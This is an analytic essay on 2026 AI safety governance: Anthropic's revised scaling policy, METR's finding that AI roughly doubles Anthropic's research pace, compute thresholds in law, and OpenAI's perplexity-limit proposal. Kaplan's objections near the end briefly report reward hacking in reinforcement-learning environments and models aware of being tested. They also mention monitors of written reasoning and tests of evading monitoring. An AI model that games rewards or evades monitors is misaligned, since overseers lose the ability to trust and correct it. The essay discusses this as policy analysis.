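Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A footnote in version 2.0 let it consider weaker safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections, but otherwise the commitment didn't depend on what other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. For each threshold, version 3.0 lists what the whole industry would need to do to keep the risk low and, separately, what Anthropic plans to do regardless. For automated AI research, for example, the industry would need a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not misuse or steal the models. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious research on security, detailed records of its AI development and outside review, but no guarantee that the models will be safe.

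The company now promises to delay a model only in certain circumstances, which depend on its competitors. Version 3.4 calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead |
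| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Competitors are close and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last situation seems the most likely, because several companies have models of similar ability and one careless competitor is enough to create it. Even in the other two, Anthropic would need strong evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, and it admits that it will often lack such evidence. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may still pause at any time, and version 3.4 states that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

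Anthropic argues in its defense that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had expected the thresholds to bring companies and governments together, but its uncertainty about its own models weakened its public case. The US government prioritized competition and growth, although California, New York and the EU began requiring companies to publish safety frameworks.

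Version 3.0 seems like a retreat. Companies make promises in advance because they will be hard to keep later, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to keep it. Anthropic states in the policy that the situation it fears, pausing alone, "has not yet arisen". Competition was also predictable, since rivals already had advanced models in 2023.

On the other hand, a promise that everyone expects a company to break offers little protection, and Anthropic announced the change while it still had time to explain it. It says it rejected the option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, which would have kept the promise only on paper.

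Anthropic replaced one of its thresholds just as it was becoming relevant. Before version 3.0 of its safety policy, the AI R&D-4 threshold applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold, compressing two years of progress into one. The change was smaller than it sounds. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to explain how it was dealing with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, but it had already begun publishing reports on that risk, and version 3.0 covers it separately.

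### A threshold stated as a rate

The threshold for AI research became the policy's main test in the autumn of 2026. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work.

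The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score had grown since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
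| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, which is in the middle of almost every range. If we treat the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure for Anthropic's models is above two. The figure is lower when it includes other developers, and METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

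The cause of the acceleration is even less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project used in its forecast. The policy requires automation to be a substantial cause of a doubling in pace, not the only cause.

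The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace of progress with the pace when AI contributed little to research, but programmers were already using AI during METR's earlier period. If that help had made progress 10% faster, the figure of 1.9 would become 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1, and Anthropic would already have passed the threshold.

A rate is also slow to measure, because it takes months of progress to estimate one. Suppose the pace of research rises steadily from normal to three times normal over a year. The pace reaches double after six months, but the average over the past year doesn't reach double until the year ends. A company that waits for the yearly average will therefore recognize the doubling six months late, and each month of delay matters more as research speeds up.

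#### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a plausible concern, especially for a company that worries about a race, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's word for its most important conclusions. METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR itself didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

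Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see steady progress with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of unreleased models. A jump alone would not meet the threshold, because the policy requires a trend that seems likely to accelerate further.

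*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version was less informative. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A yes-or-no threshold encourages this kind of reporting, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 decides the answer even when the measurement is far too uncertain to detect it.

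#### Who decided, and when

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the review, concluded from the public evidence that the threshold "has already been crossed".

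Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes what it told them:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Early November | Amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
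| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

Anthropic explained the last statement as "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements can all be true, because the safety report covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole. Anthropic could reach its decision only because the policy contains the word "expect", which makes the threshold partly a forecast. This allowed Anthropic to act before the evidence was complete, but it also makes the decision hard to audit, because anyone who disagreed would have to dispute a prediction about models that only Anthropic has seen.

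The practical consequences are unclear. Under version 3.4, a Risk Report needs an outside review if it has significant redactions and covers a highly capable model. But a *model* is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had just decided that its newest released model did not. The commitments to delay also apply only if Anthropic has such a model or is about to develop one. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself.

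### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used two main levels of danger. A model was "High" if it could strengthen existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ones. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. This distinction is useful because a model that can break into computers or speed up research may be dangerous inside the company before anyone else can use it.

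For AI research, OpenAI's Critical level was also defined partly by a rate. It required AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's factor of five is much harder to reach than Anthropic's factor of two. The pace METR estimated at Anthropic would have been far below OpenAI's Critical level by this measure. Two companies could therefore follow their own policies and report opposite results about the same speed of research.

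Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an early warning below each one and tries to make it low enough that a model won't reach the threshold before the next round of tests. If an ability doubles every 3.6 months, the warning can be at most about 56% of the threshold with tests every three months, or about 32% with tests every six months. DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every three months of fine-tuning (extra training after the main run) and every sixfold increase in effective compute.

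In 2025, DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the warning for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the capability level itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Companies may be more willing to act on such a warning because the response is milder than halting a release. But the margin between the warning and the level is only as reliable as the tests, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin because it couldn't measure one.

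OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology when it released the system in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, and the safeguards were a manageable burden for both companies. Delaying and restricting GPT-6 Astra in 2026 was a heavier burden for OpenAI.

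OpenAI's April 2025 framework made an exception for competition, as Anthropic had in version 2.0. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Fixed thresholds or regular reports

A fixed threshold commits a company while it still has little to lose, and gives its engineers a reason to build safeguards before a product depends on them. The ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest example. Fixed rules also let people catch a company breaking them. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Nobody could have identified the delay if the policy had only promised to test "regularly". Anthropic also found that it had left some basic methods out of other tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. Without those methods, a model may appear weaker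 than it is.

But Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It has also repeatedly revised its threshold for AI research as its models approached that threshold. Some of those revisions corrected ambiguities, and the July revision made the threshold harder to meet in some circumstances. Still, a threshold only weakly constrains a company that can reword it whenever it becomes inconvenient, even if every revision is reasonable.

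Version 3.0 relies more on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. This suits dangers that grow gradually, because a report can describe a model as closer to a threshold than its predecessor. It can also reflect that a more capable model with much better safeguards may be less dangerous. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors' models are just as risky, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report.

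The reports have already allowed outsiders to disagree with Anthropic in detail. In May, METR (2026) judged that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly chosen questions and had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR's estimates suggested that something like this was happening. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was skeptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it didn't have to. The August report is 186 pages long, which limits how many people will read it.

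These reports can also be out of date. METR's review of the July models appeared almost four months after the date it covered, long enough for the time horizons METR measures to double at their recent pace. An ability growing that fast would increase by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports three to six months apart. To shorten the gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned goals or automated research than earlier ones. The 30 days start only once Anthropic has noticed the greater risk and judged it significant.

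A report by itself doesn't require a company to do anything, so to keep up the pressure, version 3.0 added a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as firm commitments. One was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its *bug bounty*, a program that pays people for discovering them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system. The result is concrete, with a date and a comparison, so it works much like a threshold. But missing the goal would only have embarrassed Anthropic, whereas missing a safeguard under the old policy would have stopped a release.

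Anthropic eventually paused releases, although no rule clearly required it to. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement came 20 days after the company told investors that it had met the threshold for AI research, but the timing doesn't show that the threshold caused the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary actions toward principles it wants in legislation.

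The pause also doesn't directly address what the threshold measures. Models speed up Anthropic's research when its own staff use them, which doesn't require a public release. Anthropic had partly recognized this in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its updated roadmap, treats the speed of research separately from safeguards on individual models and promises a policy framework on that speed by January 15, 2027.

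## Computing power and perplexity as regulatory thresholds

Anthropic needed private data, outside evaluators and a forecast to decide whether it had crossed its threshold for AI research. Lawmakers have usually chosen something easier to count, the training compute that goes into a model. For a standard language model, developers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six.

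Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but less than half of California's 10^26.

The formula needs adjusting for many newer models. Some use only part of their parameters for each token, so N should include only that part. Reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results on tasks, adds operations that the formula leaves out.

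### What the laws count

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | The Commission |
| US executive order of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | The commerce secretary |
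| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | 10^26 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The legislature |

The rules differ in how they count training after the original run. The EU counts all computing power meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The executive order mentioned only the computing power used to train the model and had no separate rule for later changes.

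The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to a model only if its computing also cost more than $100 million. It also covered *distilled* models, which learn from the outputs of a larger covered model, if their computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

In the EU, using more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model creates only a presumption that it poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the AI Act lists better algorithms as one reason to do so. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions every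 year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The law has no procedure for exempting a harmless model above its threshold or adding a dangerous one below it.

### Frontier models under 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these were the most capable models available at the time. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a colleague clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic had not left out the later training stages that California counts.

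Outsiders had expected higher training compute. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, but now thinks several of them took fewer than 10^26. A developer can get its training compute from its own records, but a regulator without them could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

The word "most" in the disclosure implies that some of Anthropic's models may have exceeded 10^26 operations, and Nesov guesses that these include Mythos and Fable, the company's largest. SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained or begun training one such model, so it would still cover Anthropic. But nearly all the company's duties under SB 53 concern models above that threshold. Anthropic could release a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without the report that California requires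 for a model above 10^26. New York's law uses the same threshold. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so it would presume that this model posed systemic risk. Models below 10^25 would avoid that classification unless the Commission designated them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether any of its leading models are below 10^25.

The revoked executive order would also not have covered the model, but it might have covered the computers that trained it, because it had a separate reporting rule for any data center cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take 10^6 seconds, or under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

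Kaplan expects the gap to widen. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run. SB 53 would then not apply to that developer, however capable its models were.

### How better algorithms move the line

Suppose that a dangerous ability required 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the same ability needs only 10^26 / g^t operations after t years. The table uses the threefold yearly gain from Anthropic's safety policy example and the sixfold gain estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025):

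| Years later | Operations needed with threefold gains | With sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

By October 2026, a developer could therefore have built a model with this ability without crossing even the EU's threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10^25 for large developers, according to 机器之心. By the same arithmetic, this tenfold cut would offset about two years of gains at threefold a year, or 15 months at sixfold a year.

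The table probably exaggerates how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also describes how the Transformer, the basic design of modern language models, gains a larger advantage over an older design as scale increases. An efficiency gain measured at 10^26 operations may therefore be much smaller at 10^24.

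A fixed threshold can also become too strict. If developers keep making their training runs larger, ordinary models will eventually cross 10^26 operations, and a law meant for the most advanced systems will cover many routine ones. Whether this is a problem depends on the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to supervise only the leading developers may need to raise the threshold, while one worried about a single dangerous ability needs to lower it as algorithms improve.

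### Compute as a first filter

Training compute is still useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer chooses the size of a model and the amount of text before training begins, so it can warn a regulator months before the model is ready to test. The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. A model also can't lower its measured training compute by deliberately doing badly on a test. A high threshold spares small companies the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

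Kaplan's disclosure leaves these advantages intact. It mainly weakens laws that decide which models to cover by compute alone. The EU's system is better prepared for it because officials can add models that the threshold misses and exempt those it wrongly covers.

Lower compute requirements may matter more for proposals to slow AI by international agreement. backslashN points out that one such plan would have let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take about 10^26.

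Lawmakers could regulate developers instead of models. SB 53 already does this in part, since its strictest duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. If revenue were the only condition, the law would cover all of Anthropic's models, whatever their training compute, but it would miss a well-funded start-up that had not yet sold anything.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count all the computing a company uses to make AI more capable, including experiments. This fits Kaplan's observation that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research even though single training runs matter less. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest but would also discourage safety research, so Westover and Sheffield exempt some activities. They would rather count harmless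 work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

Lawmakers could also base thresholds on tested abilities, as AI companies do in their own safety policies. Test results are more closely related to the danger the law is meant to prevent, but they come later, and the best models soon become too capable for the tests to measure.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts four tokens in a row and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this root, or 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model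 that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. This is the training loss from the earlier discussion of sudden abilities, but measured on text the model wasn't trained on. It is also called pretraining loss because developers measure it after the model has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning.

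In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data falls to about 0.68–0.7. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Developers would then set another limit.

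Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Perplexity avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the computing power, the loss still measures how well the model predicts. Perplexity also saturates more slowly than most benchmarks.

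Because loss is a continuous measure, forecasters can estimate when models will reach a proposed limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. 机器之心 reports a log-perplexity of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half at the old pace, but in about two and a half months at the recent pace, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit and even less to invent a new kind of monitor.

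The acceleration may not be entirely real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, all from its own code.

A regulator would also have to choose a limit and, even with very precise measurements, would have little reason to prefer 0.70 to 0.72. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

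Comparing perplexity across companies takes extra work because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 and the word is one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another developer splits the word into two tokens and its model gives each a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any shared limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct. The companies would also have to use the same test data, because some text is easier to predict.

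### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's in return. He considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, first of all because it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with abilities measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
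|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, whose ability score is 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms but misses reinforcement learning, whereas California's count of operations includes reinforcement learning but misses better algorithms.

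Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements", so a limit could combine loss with an ability score. But the relationship between the two has changed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, but that ability scores have not accelerated as much.

Kaplan also expects developers to find ways around a limit. They could make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse by changing how training ends, or by training partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so this would barely hurt a company's sales. But a company could lower its score on an index of abilities only by selling a worse product or lying about it. Davidmanheim accepts that a company could easily sabotage its result on a particular set of text but thinks most other plausible measures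 are easier to manipulate.

Kaplan is most concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. He supports this with an automated test of misaligned behavior on four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

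This evidence is thin. It suggests that larger models behaved better, but it doesn't compare small models given different amounts of reinforcement learning, which is what the objection is about. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that the largest model was the most aware that it might be in a test. Lower loss also carries a risk, because models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects better models to also be better monitors.

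Lorica, citing Kaplan's post, reports that a limit on individual models also wouldn't stop a company from using the pause to find better training methods. Progress could jump once the limit was lifted. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, therefore prefers to cap the computing power available to companies or require a delay before they use new models.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test unreleased models. Companies might also wait some days before using a new model for their own research. His plan would be much harder to evade than a single number, but it would again require many of the judgments that made Anthropic's own threshold hard to apply.

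### Access at the government's discretion

In 2026, the US government's role in model releases depended heavily on officials' decisions. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

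On September 29 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a separate agreement on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

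Discretion lets officials act on a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or on a danger lawmakers didn't anticipate. But a developer can't calculate in advance whether officials will intervene, so it doesn't know which protections to prepare or when. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether officials treat similar models alike. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Anyone forecasting the release of a leading American model therefore has to allow for up to 30 days of government access beforehand and a possible order like the one that kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days.
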